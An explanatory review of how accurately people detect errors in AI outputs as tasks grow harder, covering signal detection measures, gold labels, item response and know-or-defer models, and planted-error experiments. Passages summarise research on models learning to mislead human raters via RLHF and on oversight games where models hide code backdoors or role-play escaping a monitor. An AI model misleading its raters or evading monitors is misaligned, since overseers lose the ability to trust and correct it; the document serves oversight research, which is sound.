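# Human accuracy at detecting errors in model outputs as task difficulty rises

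## What counts as catching an error, and how it is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, produce fluent answers, summaries and programs, and the wrong ones tend to read as smoothly as the right ones. Developers, employers and regulators therefore rely on people to judge them. Some of these raters are anonymous users who spend a minute on each item, while others are doctors, lawyers or mathematicians reading in their own field. Researchers study how often such readers notice mistakes, and how that changes as models take on harder work.

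One reason to collect people's judgements is to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers have people rate a model's outputs, often by choosing the better of two answers. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, because asking a person about every output in a training run would cost far too much. Finally, they adjust the original model so that its outputs score higher with the reward model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish whether an output is correct, whether a person rates it as correct, and whether the reward model gives it a high score. Only the reward model's score drives the training. If raters overlook a mistake, it enters the data as an example of good work, and the reward model learns to score it highly.

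People also check outputs before anyone acts on them. For example, a radiologist reviews the regions of a head scan that an AI tool has marked as possible bleeding, and a programmer reads generated code before merging it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems. According to Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, this kind of error detection is limited by how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is of identifying them, and how effective the available interventions are. The word "difficulty" tends to conflate the first, which is a property of the error, with the second, which is a property of the overseer.

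### Three meanings of difficulty

"Harder" can describe the task, the error, or the competence gap, which is the difference between what the task demands and what the rater could do unaided. A harder task takes more skill or time, as an Olympiad problem does compared with a grade-school sum. Errors also vary in how hard they are to spot, even in solutions to the same problem. A wrong sign in line 14 of a derivation is harder to notice than a final answer of minus three apples. The competence gap depends on the rater, so a question about the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language, is routine for a fluent speaker and nearly impossible for anyone else.

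In practice all of these tend to rise together, which makes it hard to say which of them hurts raters, but experimenters can vary them separately. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had a language model draft solutions that argued for wrong answers to difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics. They then asked experts, most of them with doctorates, to rework the drafts until a non-expert with a calculator and an internet connection could plausibly believe them. The experts changed 165 of the 198 drafts, so for most questions the error became subtler while the task stayed the same. Giving one of those solutions to a chemist and then to a historian would widen the competence gap while keeping both the task and the error fixed.

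Task difficulty seems to matter even when experts only have to check a solution. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), mathematicians with doctoral-level expertise looked for the earliest wrong step in solutions written by models. On competition problems, they became hesitant whenever they were unsure how to solve the problem themselves, and their speed and quality suffered, so Zheng and colleagues gave them the reference solutions. This is feedback from annotators rather than a controlled comparison, but these annotators were far better placed than most raters, who get no reference solution.

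### Noticing, locating and correcting

A reader may sense that an output contains an error without being able to locate it, or may locate the error without knowing how to correct it. Approvals and rejections are enough to train some reward models, but a doctor about to file a note needs the correction.

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) scored detecting, locating and correcting an error separately. Two doctors reviewed 569 clinical notes, each either correct or containing one error inserted by the researchers. The notes were not ordinary model output. Doctor 1 correctly judged whether a note contained an error 80% of the time, and Doctor 2 did so 72% of the time. When they also had to identify the sentence containing the error, they scored 66% and 67%. Doctor 2 did better on corrections, averaging 0.71 on a scale of similarity to the reference correction, compared with 0.45 for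 Doctor 1. That difference is probably partly an artefact, because Doctor 1 wrote longer corrections and the scale rewards similar wording. This does not explain the drop in accuracy between detecting and locating errors, which for Doctor 1 was from 76% to 42% on the notes from real hospitals.

The gap between noticing an error and correctly identifying what is wrong seems to depend on the field. In Recchia and colleagues' data, a legal expert flagged 82% of the flawed sentences in model-written legal arguments, but gave the same reason as the reference annotation for only 59%. For Lojban, both figures were 87%, perhaps because a grammar rule leaves less room for disagreement about what is wrong. A language model judged whether two descriptions matched, and an expert who described a real but different problem got no credit, so the 59% may be somewhat too low.

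Models that check other systems' work have the same trouble. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), the strongest model correctly judged 81.6% of steps but found the first error only 65.8% of the time. An early mistake makes many later steps wrong, so it is easier to see that a later step is wrong than to find the first error.

Asking raters what they saw also helps separate error detection from general distrust, since someone who distrusts everything will reject many wrong outputs by accident. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an experiment with language models as overseers, therefore records a "right-reason hit" only when the overseer names the criterion that the output violated. Most studies of human raters collect only the verdict, so the standard measures are based on that.

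### Detection, false alarms and sensitivity

The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that a rater flags as wrong. The miss rate is the share of wrong outputs that the rater accepts. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the rater flags.

A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate beside it. As *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out, if false alarms cost nothing, a checker could detect every error by rejecting everything. To separate skill from mere readiness to flag, researchers borrow signal detection theory from the psychology of perception. Suppose every output arouses some amount of suspicion in the rater. For correct outputs the amounts form a bell curve, and for wrong outputs they form a second bell curve of the same width, shifted upwards. The rater flags whatever exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written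 d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in units of their spread. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard estimate, which in terms of flags on wrong outputs reads

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It turns a rate into a position on the bell curve: 50% becomes 0, and lower rates become negative. A companion quantity, the criterion, is minus one half of the sum of the same two z values. A positive criterion means that the rater is slow to flag.

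For example, a rater who catches 60% of wrong outputs and flags 10% of correct ones has z values of 0.25 and −1.28, which give a d′ of about 1.5 and a criterion of about 0.5. If the same rater is told to be much more careful to avoid false alarms, and the false alarm rate falls to 2%, the detection rate drops to about 30%. If the rater is told to flag anything doubtful, and the false alarm rate rises to 30%, the detection rate rises to about 84%. The rater's ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones, measured by d′, is the same in all three cases. A rater with a d′ of zero flags correct and wrong outputs equally often, whatever the rate.

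The detection model in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* connects this measure to the meanings of difficulty. In that model, an error has size b, and the rater receives evidence of precision I. This precision is the sum of baseline evidence, the rater's task-specific capability times the number of inspection steps, and any contribution from an automated checker. The miss rate is Φ(a − b√I), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and the permitted false alarm rate fixes a, so d′ = b√I. A subtler error lowers b, and a less competent rater lowers I. If b is halved for the rater above and false alarms stay at 10%, detection falls from 60% to about 30%. Making up for that through competence or extra inspection would take four times the precision. The formula has no separate term for how hard the task is to do, so in this model that difficulty can affect detection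 only by making errors subtler or the rater's evidence poorer. The model is an idealisation, and its normal distributions are an assumption.

A rater who catches 20 errors out of 20 has an infinite z value. To avoid this, *Beyond Accuracy* applies the usual log-linear correction, which adds half an item to each count and one to each total.

A bigger problem is that papers differ in which result they count as positive, so "false positive" can mean different things. For Wen and colleagues, a false positive is a wrong output that a person judged correct, so their false positive rate is the miss rate. *Beyond Accuracy* counts rejection as positive, so its false alarms are correct outputs that the overseer rejected. Recchia and colleagues count correct solutions as positive, which makes their "specificity" the detection rate. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) count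 accepting advice as positive, so a false alarm is following wrong advice.

Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, on subjects ranging from skin cancer to deepfakes, and looked at cases where a person's own judgement differed from the AI's. People adopted the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. The paper counts adopting a correct answer as a hit, which gives a hit rate of 34% and a false alarm rate of 20%. If flagging a wrong answer counts as the hit instead, the same data give a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 66%. In both versions d′ is about 0.4. The 80% taken alone overstates how well people spotted errors, because they mostly stuck to their first opinion and so also rejected two thirds of the correct answers.

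### Why accuracy misleads

The most common summary of a rater's performance is accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right. It depends heavily on how many of the outputs are wrong. For example, a rater who catches 60% of errors and flags 10% of correct outputs is right about 60% of the wrong outputs and 90% of the correct ones, so the same rater will have lower accuracy on a mediocre model's outputs than on a good model's.

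| | 200 of 1,000 wrong | 20 of 1,000 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs flagged | 120 | 12 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 80 | 8 |
| Correct outputs flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Correct outputs accepted | 720 | 882 |
| Rater's accuracy | 84% | 89.4% |
| Accuracy of accepting everything | 80% | 98% |
| Flags that are right | 120 of 200 | 12 of 110 |

The rater is a little more accurate on the mediocre model's outputs than someone who approves everything unread. With no change in the rater, accuracy rises on the good model's outputs, but it is well below the 98% that approving everything would achieve, and almost nine in ten flags are mistaken.

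The rater's work in the second batch, catching 12 errors with 98 needless flags, is still worthwhile if a missed error does more than about eight times as much harm as a false alarm, which is surely true of some drug doses but not of most typos. But a rater with the same d′ who set the threshold purely to maximise accuracy would flag about one of the thousand outputs and miss nearly all of the 20 errors.

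The distortion can also run the other way. Recchia and colleagues report a baseline from a single clinician who checked 222 answers that a GPT-4 model had given to medical exam questions. They had picked the questions largely because the model got them wrong, so 160 of the answers were flawed. The clinician caught 44% of the flawed answers and rejected 8% of the correct ones, for an accuracy of 58%. Rejecting all 222 unread would have given an accuracy of 72%. Had only a fifth of the answers been flawed, the clinician's same two rates would have produced an accuracy of about 82%. Accuracy therefore depends as much on the mix of questions as on the clinician, and cannot show on its own whether oversight works. This is a particular problem for comparisons across difficulty, because models make more errors on harder tasks, which is enough to shift a rater's accuracy.

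### Where gold labels come from

Calculating any of these rates requires knowing which outputs are wrong. Researchers score raters against a gold label, the verdict they treat as true. Wen and colleagues count a program as correct if it passes all the tests written for its problem, 34 on average. For questions about long texts, they use the consensus of three to five readers who had no time limit, and compare it with the verdicts of raters who had three minutes. In other studies, a panel of experts decides, or the researchers plant the errors themselves so that they know where each one is.

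Planting errors does not remove all doubt about what is wrong with a solution. Recchia and colleagues started from 187 university-level science and mathematics questions with worked solutions and had a model corrupt each solution. After manual review, they kept only 95 questions. They dropped the others because the original contained mistakes, the solution was too thin to verify, or the model had failed to introduce a reasonable error.

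Labels that depend on expert judgement become less reliable as the material gets harder. Zheng and colleagues gave each mathematical solution to three annotators and added up to two more until three of them agreed. Even with the reference solution in front of them, the first three annotators agreed on only 66.7% of flawed solutions to grade-school problems and 47.8% of those in the hardest Olympiad-level set. True agreement was lower, because both figures exclude the roughly 30% of solutions that Zheng and colleagues discarded, mostly because no three of the five annotators could agree.

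What counts as an error becomes less clear as problems get harder. Among solutions with the right final answer, annotators found a faulty step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to problems in the hardest set. A study that takes its gold labels from the final answer would label all of these solutions correct, and would score a careful rater who flagged the faulty step as having raised a false alarm.

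In medicine, experts may disagree with the answer key. Two clinicians answered each of the 319 exam questions from which Recchia and colleagues drew their 222, with internet access and a median of 29 minutes per question. In 97 cases, neither clinician gave the official answer. The questions may have been too hard, the key may have been wrong (as later audits of other expert-written keys have found), or doctors trained for British practice may have disagreed with the answers to an American exam. Recchia and colleagues could not tell which, and excluded the 97 questions.

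Excluding doubtful items is sensible, but it removes many of the cases raters would have struggled with most, so people look better at hard tasks than they are. Keeping those items makes people look worse than they are, and the effect is large when errors are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and the key also marks 20 correct ones as wrong. A flawless rater would flag only the 20 real errors out of the 40 marked in the key, for a detection rate of 50%.

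## Gradual decline or collapse: models of detection as tasks get harder

A detection rate measures how often a rater catches errors at one level of difficulty. Developers usually want to know the rate at the next level up, where they have little data and often no gold labels, so they have to assume how detection changes with difficulty. If it declines gradually, they can see the decline and add other checks in time, but if it collapses, good results on last year's easier tasks give no warning. A few simple models produce each of these patterns.

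### A smooth curve

Item response theory, the statistics behind standardised tests, sets a person's ability against a question's difficulty. In the common two-parameter version, which *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) applies to AI systems as test takers, the chance of success is σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is ability, b is difficulty, a is the slope, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. For error detection, b is the difficulty of noticing a particular error, and success means flagging the output. If noticing the error takes the same skills as doing the task, b − θ is the competence gap. Adding a floor and a ceiling gives

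P(flag) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) · σ(a(θ − b)).

The guessing floor, γ, is the chance that a rater flags an output when its error is far too hard for them to notice. On a test, it is the chance of guessing the right answer. In *Repeatability of Foveal Sensitivity Measured Using Adaptive Optics Microperimetry*, a study of eyesight, it is the rate at which people report seeing a light when there is none. For a rater, it is the false alarm rate, because an output whose error they can't see looks like a correct one. If the task is to choose the better of two answers, the floor is 50%.

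The lapse rate, λ, accounts for misses unrelated to difficulty, such as those caused by a misclick or a skipped paragraph. *Gibbs-Slice Sampling Algorithm for Estimating the Four-Parameter Logistic Model* reports that Barton and Lord added a ceiling of this kind to the test model because able examinees sometimes fail easy questions.

The slope, a, determines how suddenly detection falls. As the slope increases, the curve approaches a step. The table shows two imaginary raters, both with a floor of 10% and a lapse rate of 2%.

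| Ability minus difficulty | Detection, slope 1 | Detection, slope 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 98% |
| 1 | 74% | 96% |
| 0 | 54% | 54% |
| −1 | 34% | 12% |
| −2 | 20% | 10% |

Anyone who tested the second rater only on the two easier levels would see scores of 98% and 96% and probably conclude that the rater could handle harder tasks. Two levels later, the rater does little better than flagging at random. So the logistic model is compatible with both gradual decline and collapse, and the practical question is how steep the slope is.

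Theoretical work on oversight often leaves open whether detection declines gradually or collapses. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) assumes only that a judge's accuracy increases with the judge's capability, which is true of both raters in the table. A result that needs only this assumption applies to both raters, but it cannot show how difficult a task a judge can handle.

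Researchers can also estimate annotators' ability and item difficulty without gold labels. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) mentions GLAD, a 2009 method that infers both from the annotators' labels. Methods like this depend on annotators making mistakes on different items. If nearly everyone misses the same error, the item looks like an easy one that nearly everyone got right.

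### Know or defer

A simpler account of detection leaves out partial ability and assumes that a rater either knows the answer to a question or has no idea. Raters reject the model's answer if they know it is wrong and otherwise accept it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suggest that this strategy partly explains why model-assisted people did well in an earlier experiment.

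Suppose that the rater knows the answers to a share k of the questions, and that the model is right on a share m of the rest. The known questions all end up with the right answer, which contributes k. On the remaining 1 − k the final answer is the model's, which contributes (1 − k)m. The accuracy of rater and model together is therefore

k + (1 − k)m.

If q is the model's accuracy on the questions the rater knows, the model alone scores kq + (1 − k)m. Subtracting this from the combined score, k + (1 − k)m, gives the rater's contribution, k(1 − q), which is the share of questions that the rater knows and the model gets wrong. Once the model correctly answers every question the rater knows, q is 1 and the rater adds nothing, even if the rater knows a lot and the model still makes many mistakes on other questions.

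Here is a rater who knows 40% of the answers, working with three successive models.

| | Older model | Newer model | Newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy where the rater knows the answer (q) | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| Model's accuracy on the rest (m) | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Model alone | 68% | 80% | 88% |
| Model and rater together | 76% | 82% | 88% |
| Detection rate | 25% | 10% | 0% |

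Joint accuracy improves with every model, but the detection rate falls to zero. An organisation that tracked only joint accuracy would see improvement, even though all of the newest model's mistakes, 12% of its answers, go undetected.

A rater's contribution depends on how many answers the rater knows that the model gets wrong. A specialist who knows only 5% of the answers, all on a subject where the model is wrong half the time, adds 2.5 percentage points. A generalist who knows 60% of the answers, of which the model gets 99% right, adds 0.6. Harder questions reduce k, the share of answers the rater knows, but the contribution can disappear long before k reaches zero, because the answers people still know tend to be ones that models also get right.

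*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* makes a similar assumption about a judge who hears two AI consultants. It assumes that when the consultants agree, the judge almost always adopts their answer. Under this assumption, the judge almost never catches a mistake that both consultants make and can only help where they disagree.

Real knowledge is patchier than the know-or-defer model allows. *Estimation of item parameters and examinees' mastery probability in each domain* analysed the Korean Medical Licensing Examination with a model in which a candidate needs to have mastered every domain that a question draws on. On the average question, candidates who lacked at least one of those domains still had a 65% chance of answering correctly, and candidates who had mastered them all had a 23% chance of answering incorrectly. Luck presumably explains some of the 65%, but partial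 knowledge must explain some of it too. A rater with similarly partial knowledge might notice that an answer looks odd without knowing the right one, and the know-or-defer model does not include that possibility.

### Long arguments

Work can also become harder to check simply by getting longer. Suppose a rater judges each step of an argument correctly with probability 0.98, and mistakes on different steps are independent. The chance of judging all n steps correctly is then 0.98^n, which is 90% for 5 steps, 36% for 50, and about 0.004% for 500. Going from 50 steps to 500 makes a fairly unreliable check useless, even though the individual steps are no harder.

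The 36% is the chance of judging all 50 steps correctly, not the chance of detecting an error. If a 50-step argument contains one wrong step, the rater still has a 98% chance of catching it when they reach it. But a rater who wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps will object somewhere in 64% of sound 50-step arguments. To be useful, the rater has to become more reluctant to flag steps, and will then miss more errors.

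Signal detection theory gives an estimate of how error detection declines as arguments get longer. A rater who catches 98% of wrong steps and flags 2% of correct ones has a sensitivity (d′) of about 4.1 for each step. To keep false alarms to 10% of whole arguments, the rater can flag only about 0.2% of correct steps in a 50-step argument, and with the same d′ the chance of catching the wrong step falls to 89%. Under the same 10% limit, it falls to 72% for 500 steps. Detection of a single error therefore declines gradually with length, even though the chance of judging every step correctly collapses.

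Independence is also a strong assumption. If a few readers who have misunderstood the subject make all the mistakes, many more than 36% of readings will be free of mistakes. An early error can also lead to an absurd result later on, which gives the reader another chance to notice it. But some errors are visible only when steps are compared, as when a proof uses one word in two senses, and checking each line separately will not reveal them.

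### How averages hide cliffs

Most studies report a group's average detection rate, and the average curve can have a different shape from every individual curve. For example, ten raters might have thresholds at difficulty 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, with each rater catching every error below their threshold and none above it. All ten would catch an error at difficulty 0.5, seven at 3.5, five at 5.5 and one at 9.5. The group's detection rate would fall by 10 percentage points per level, even though each rater's rate dropped straight from 100% to zero. If more of the thresholds were near the middle, the average would be S-shaped and a logistic curve would fit it well.

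Psychologists who study learning have known for decades that a group average can hide sudden changes in individuals. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* cites a warning by the psychologist William Estes that infinitely many sets of individual curves can produce the same mean curve. When people discover a rule suddenly but at different times, the group appears to learn it gradually. In *Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation*, a conventional average over 20 subjects produced a smooth, S-shaped curve that hid the jumps at breaks between sessions.

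The difference affects staffing. At difficulty 5.5, the group in the example catches half of the errors because five raters catch all of them and five catch none, so it makes sense to identify the five who catch them. If each rater instead caught half of the errors independently, it would make sense to give each output to several raters.

To tell a gradual decline from a collapse, researchers need many results from each rater, on both wrong and correct outputs, at several levels of difficulty. With ten wrong outputs per level, a rater's detection rate of 50% has a standard error of 16 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish the two patterns. With a hundred wrong outputs per level, the standard error falls to 5 points.

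The most direct test of know-or-defer is to have raters answer the questions themselves before they see the model's answers. If know-or-defer is correct, raters will catch nearly every error on the questions they got right (apart from lucky guesses) and almost none on the others. If detection instead follows a smooth curve, raters should catch blatant errors more often than subtle ones even among the questions they could not answer. Experimenters can test the chain model by lengthening the argument while keeping the individual steps equally hard.

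Another test is to ask the same raters to flag more or less readily. Perception research has an all-or-none theory of its own, high-threshold theory, in which an observer either detects a signal or guesses. *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold*, a study of eyesight in mice, gives its formula for removing the guesses from a hit rate. Rearranged, it reads

detection rate = p + (1 − p) × false alarm rate,

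where p is the share of errors that the observer truly detects. This is the algebra of know-or-defer again, with random flags in place of the model's correct answers. For the earlier example of a rater who catches 60% of errors with 10% false alarms, p is about 56%. Signal detection theory put that rater's detection rate at 84% when false alarms rose to 30%, and at 30% when they fell to 2%. The all-or-none theory predicts 69% and 56%. Differences of that size would show up in a modest experiment.

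### Is checking easier than producing?

All of these models can allow for people checking work they could not do themselves. In the logistic model, noticing an error would be easier than doing the task, which would shift the whole curve towards harder tasks. In know-or-defer, k would become the share of answers the rater can verify, which may be far larger than the share the rater could have produced. If this advantage were fixed, the decline would start at harder tasks but keep the same shape.

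For some tasks, checking an answer is far easier than producing one. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product. This is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, adds Sudoku puzzles and large websites. Such a website takes teams of engineers years to write, but anyone can quickly see whether it works.

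Checking an answer is usually said to be easier than producing one because only producing it requires a search. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) notes that anyone who can check answers can also produce them, by proposing candidates and testing each until one passes, so the gap between the two is the effort of searching. Whether that search can always be avoided is, roughly, the P versus NP problem in computer science. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares the gap to the difference between recognising and recalling something in human memory.

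These examples are a selected sample, though. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, so a puzzle from that class cannot show that checking is easy in general. With Wei's website, it takes a minute to see that the pages load and the photographs appear. But showing that no sequence of requests will ever expose a user's password means accounting for every possible input, and a reviewer might spend longer on that than the programmer spent on the code.

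The difficulty of checking an answer also depends on how many answers are acceptable, as *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains. If a question has exactly one right answer, anyone who can produce it can check someone else's by comparing the two, so checking is no harder than producing. If there are many right answers, the producer can choose one that is clearly correct, while the checker has to judge any answer submitted, including borderline cases. Whether this makes checking harder depends on how complicated the boundary is between right and wrong answers. There are infinitely many odd numbers, for example, but checking whether a number is odd only requires looking at its last digit.

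Checking a plain fact may be no easier than recalling it. A person who has never heard of a treaty cannot say when it was signed, or tell whether 1741 is right, without looking it up. *The Future of Facts* cites earlier work that found one language model was as good at checking answers to factual questions as at producing them, and other work in which models were better at producing than at checking. *Rubric Curriculum RL* describes checking in creative work and other fields without an exact test as an approximate judgement of quality. Choosing outputs this way improves their average quality but does not guarantee that any particular one is correct.

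An easy check may also test the wrong thing. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes hypothetical worked solutions whose reasoning is valid or flawed and whose final answer is a digit from 0 to 9. A judge who reads only the final digit sorts the twenty possible combinations into ten groups, each containing a valid solution and a flawed one. Giving the judge a longer or more careful rubric does not separate them. In the logistic model, this judge stays at the guessing floor for detecting flawed reasoning, whatever their ability.

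For hard mathematics the evidence is mixed. The annotators in *ProcessBench* struggled to check solutions to problems they were unsure how to solve. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test built on frontier-level mathematics, is more encouraging. Three AI models checked their own solutions step by step, and the share of steps they judged correctly was nearly always higher than the share they had written correctly. But accuracy is again a weak measure, because a checker that approved every step would get the same score for checking as for writing, and one that rejected every step would score higher for checking whenever most steps were wrong. Checking more accurately than writing is therefore a low bar, and people might do better or worse than the models did.

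All of this assumes that errors are accidental. Checking becomes harder when training has selected for outputs that pass review.

### Oversight as a game between models

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, fitted a smooth curve to the results of contests between overseers and the systems they oversee. They call the overseer the Guard and its opponent, which tries to get past it, the Houdini. Both players are always language models, never people.

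Each model gets one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. Elo ratings come from chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win:

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)),

where E_G and E_H are the ratings of the Guard and the Houdini. Equal ratings give 50%, and a Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins 9% of the time. This is the logistic curve from item response theory in other units, with the Guard's rating as ability, the Houdini's as difficulty, and neither a floor nor a lapse rate.

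Engels and colleagues then examined how these ratings depend on general ability, which they measured using scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected ratings to stay flat among models too weak to play, then rise in a straight line with ability, then flatten again once extra ability no longer helps, as with perfect players of noughts and crosses. Ratings in a simple counting game roughly showed all three phases. For the oversight games, they chose among straight and partly flat lines using a statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters.

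There were four such games, played by up to 14 models:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one secret enemy through discussion. Ratings rose with general ability in both roles, and faster for the Guards.
- In Debate, a judge decides between two models arguing opposite answers. On most of the question sets, better models made better judges but no more successful debaters.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a malicious function in a program and the Guard inspects it. Here the Houdinis gained more from general ability than the Guards did.
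- In Wargames, a role-play, an AI tries to escape from a company while a monitor tries to stop it. Guards improved with general ability, while Houdinis hardly did.

The Backdoor Code result is weak evidence about detection, although it looks worrying. A Houdini loses if its backdoor is noticed or does not work, and stronger models won more often because they wrote more working backdoors. Their working backdoors were no better at escaping notice than those from weaker models. The rules also do not penalize a Guard for flagging a clean program, so a Guard that flagged everything would never lose to a hidden backdoor.

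Engels and colleagues also used the fitted lines to study oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply as they do in the chain model. Adding stages narrows the gap at each one but creates more chances to fail. For an opponent 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, and with the best number of stages, they estimate success at 51.7% for Debate (where random guessing would get 50%), 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames.

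These estimates extrapolate beyond the data. The 14 models' general scores ranged from 1103 to 1377, so no two players were more than 274 points apart, and the calculation assumes that the fitted lines continue without flattening. It also treats the stages as independent, which Engels and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong. Applying the results to people is a larger extrapolation. Human reviewers have no Chatbot Arena score, and a line fitted to language models does not show how a programmer or a doctor would fare against a stronger opponent. Placing people on the same scale would require having them play the Guard, preferably with some clean programs mixed in.

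## Experiments with planted errors

In experiments with planted errors, researchers put known mistakes into some outputs, leave others clean, and count how many of each kind the raters flag. They have done this with summaries, code, ratings of teaching videos and draft replies to patients. Because they know what each mistake is, they can also check whether a rater who flagged an output had found the planted mistake.

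*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested whether criticisms written by a language model help people judge summaries. Raters who saw the criticisms listed more flaws, but they might have picked up some false ones from the model. So the researchers also asked writers for deliberately misleading summaries, each with a planted flaw that would be hard to detect, and had the same writers check which raters found it.

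### How many planted errors raters miss

Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a short story. Raters had no time limit, and the instructions told them to take long enough to cover every possible criticism at least 90% of the time. Without help, they found the intended flaw only 27% of the time, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Saunders and colleagues did not consider the task hard, and it took people about ten minutes at most. The instructions also told raters to read only as much of the source text as they needed, which probably made them miss some of the flaws.

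In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors added subtle bugs to Python code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. Other contractors then reviewed the altered code. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review, but they caught substantially fewer of the bugs than two language models did. McAleese and colleagues attributed this mainly to the contractors writing shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries, and lastly to the difficulty of the bugs.

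Two studies from 2026 give detection rates for people reviewing an AI system's work. In the first, *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), twelve experts with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI judge's scores, with its reasons, and rated their agreement with each score, also from 1 to 5. The researchers had moved some of the AI judge's scores by at least two points. If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a flag, the experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors and flagged 10% of the scores that were about right, for a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh.

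The second study, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), gave 36 programmers six short tasks each and a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code. Participants could hand over the code only after it passed some automatic checks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect, which passed the checks, in two others, and had a visible defect, which failed them, in the remaining two. Of the 71 silent defects with usable results, participants fixed 28 (39%) and recognised another four but did not manage to fix them, so the detection rate was about 45%.

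### Subtle errors and hard problems

The EduPanel results fit the signal detection model described earlier surprisingly well. In that model, doubling the size of an error doubles d′. In the EduPanel results, d′ nearly doubles when calculated at the overall false alarm rate of 10%.

| Change to the AI's score | Detection rate | d′ | d′ per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% | 0.73 | 0.36 |
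| 3 points | 41% | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| 4 points | 55% | 1.41 | 0.35 |

This looks like a gradual decline, at least for the group as a whole, but with only 26 planted errors, such a close fit must be partly luck. The experts could also notice a wrong score unusually easily, by comparing it with the score they had given the same video themselves. Few reviewers of code or medical notes have their own version to compare against.

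In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, detection depended heavily on which silent defect the participants got.

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Mean confidence (out of 5) | Mean time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class timetable | Merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 | 8.7 |
| Attendance | Drops people from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 | 7.3 |
| Equipment log | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 | 7.9 |
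| Waiting list | Keeps the first request listed, not the earliest made | 5 of 11 | 4.27 | 6.4 |
| Class tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 | 10.1 |
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 | 6.1 |

All six tasks asked for a single short function, so the differences probably come mostly from the defects. Anyone who enters a charge and an equal refund will see that the billing total is wrong. The timetable defect appears only when one class ends at the same minute the next begins. Participants spent longer on the timetable than on billing and were nearly as confident in the result, but only one fixed the timetable defect.

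More skilled programmers did better. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the individual percentages are rough. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which suggests that the advantage came from knowing Python rather than from being used to delegating work.

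None of these comparisons varies the difficulty of the task itself. McAleese and colleagues came closer in a side experiment on competitive programming, which used the model's own mistakes and judged correctness with a test suite. Contractors saw two solutions to the same problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to choose the correct one without running any code. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder. But the errors in solutions to hard problems may also have been subtler, which could explain some or all of the drop.

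### Why the silent defects got through

In 65 of the 71 cases where programmers missed a silent defect, they went beyond the compulsory checks. In 23 of these, the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the example from the task description or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases they examined something specific to the task, and 35 of those checks produced evidence of the defect. In five cases, the participant had this evidence on screen but did not recognise what it meant.

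Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had missed a defect. For 34 of the 43 silent defects they failed to fix, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the difference must be the time it took to make the fix. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were also more useful than their confidence ratings. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves almost a full point more thorough, on average, on the one they fixed.

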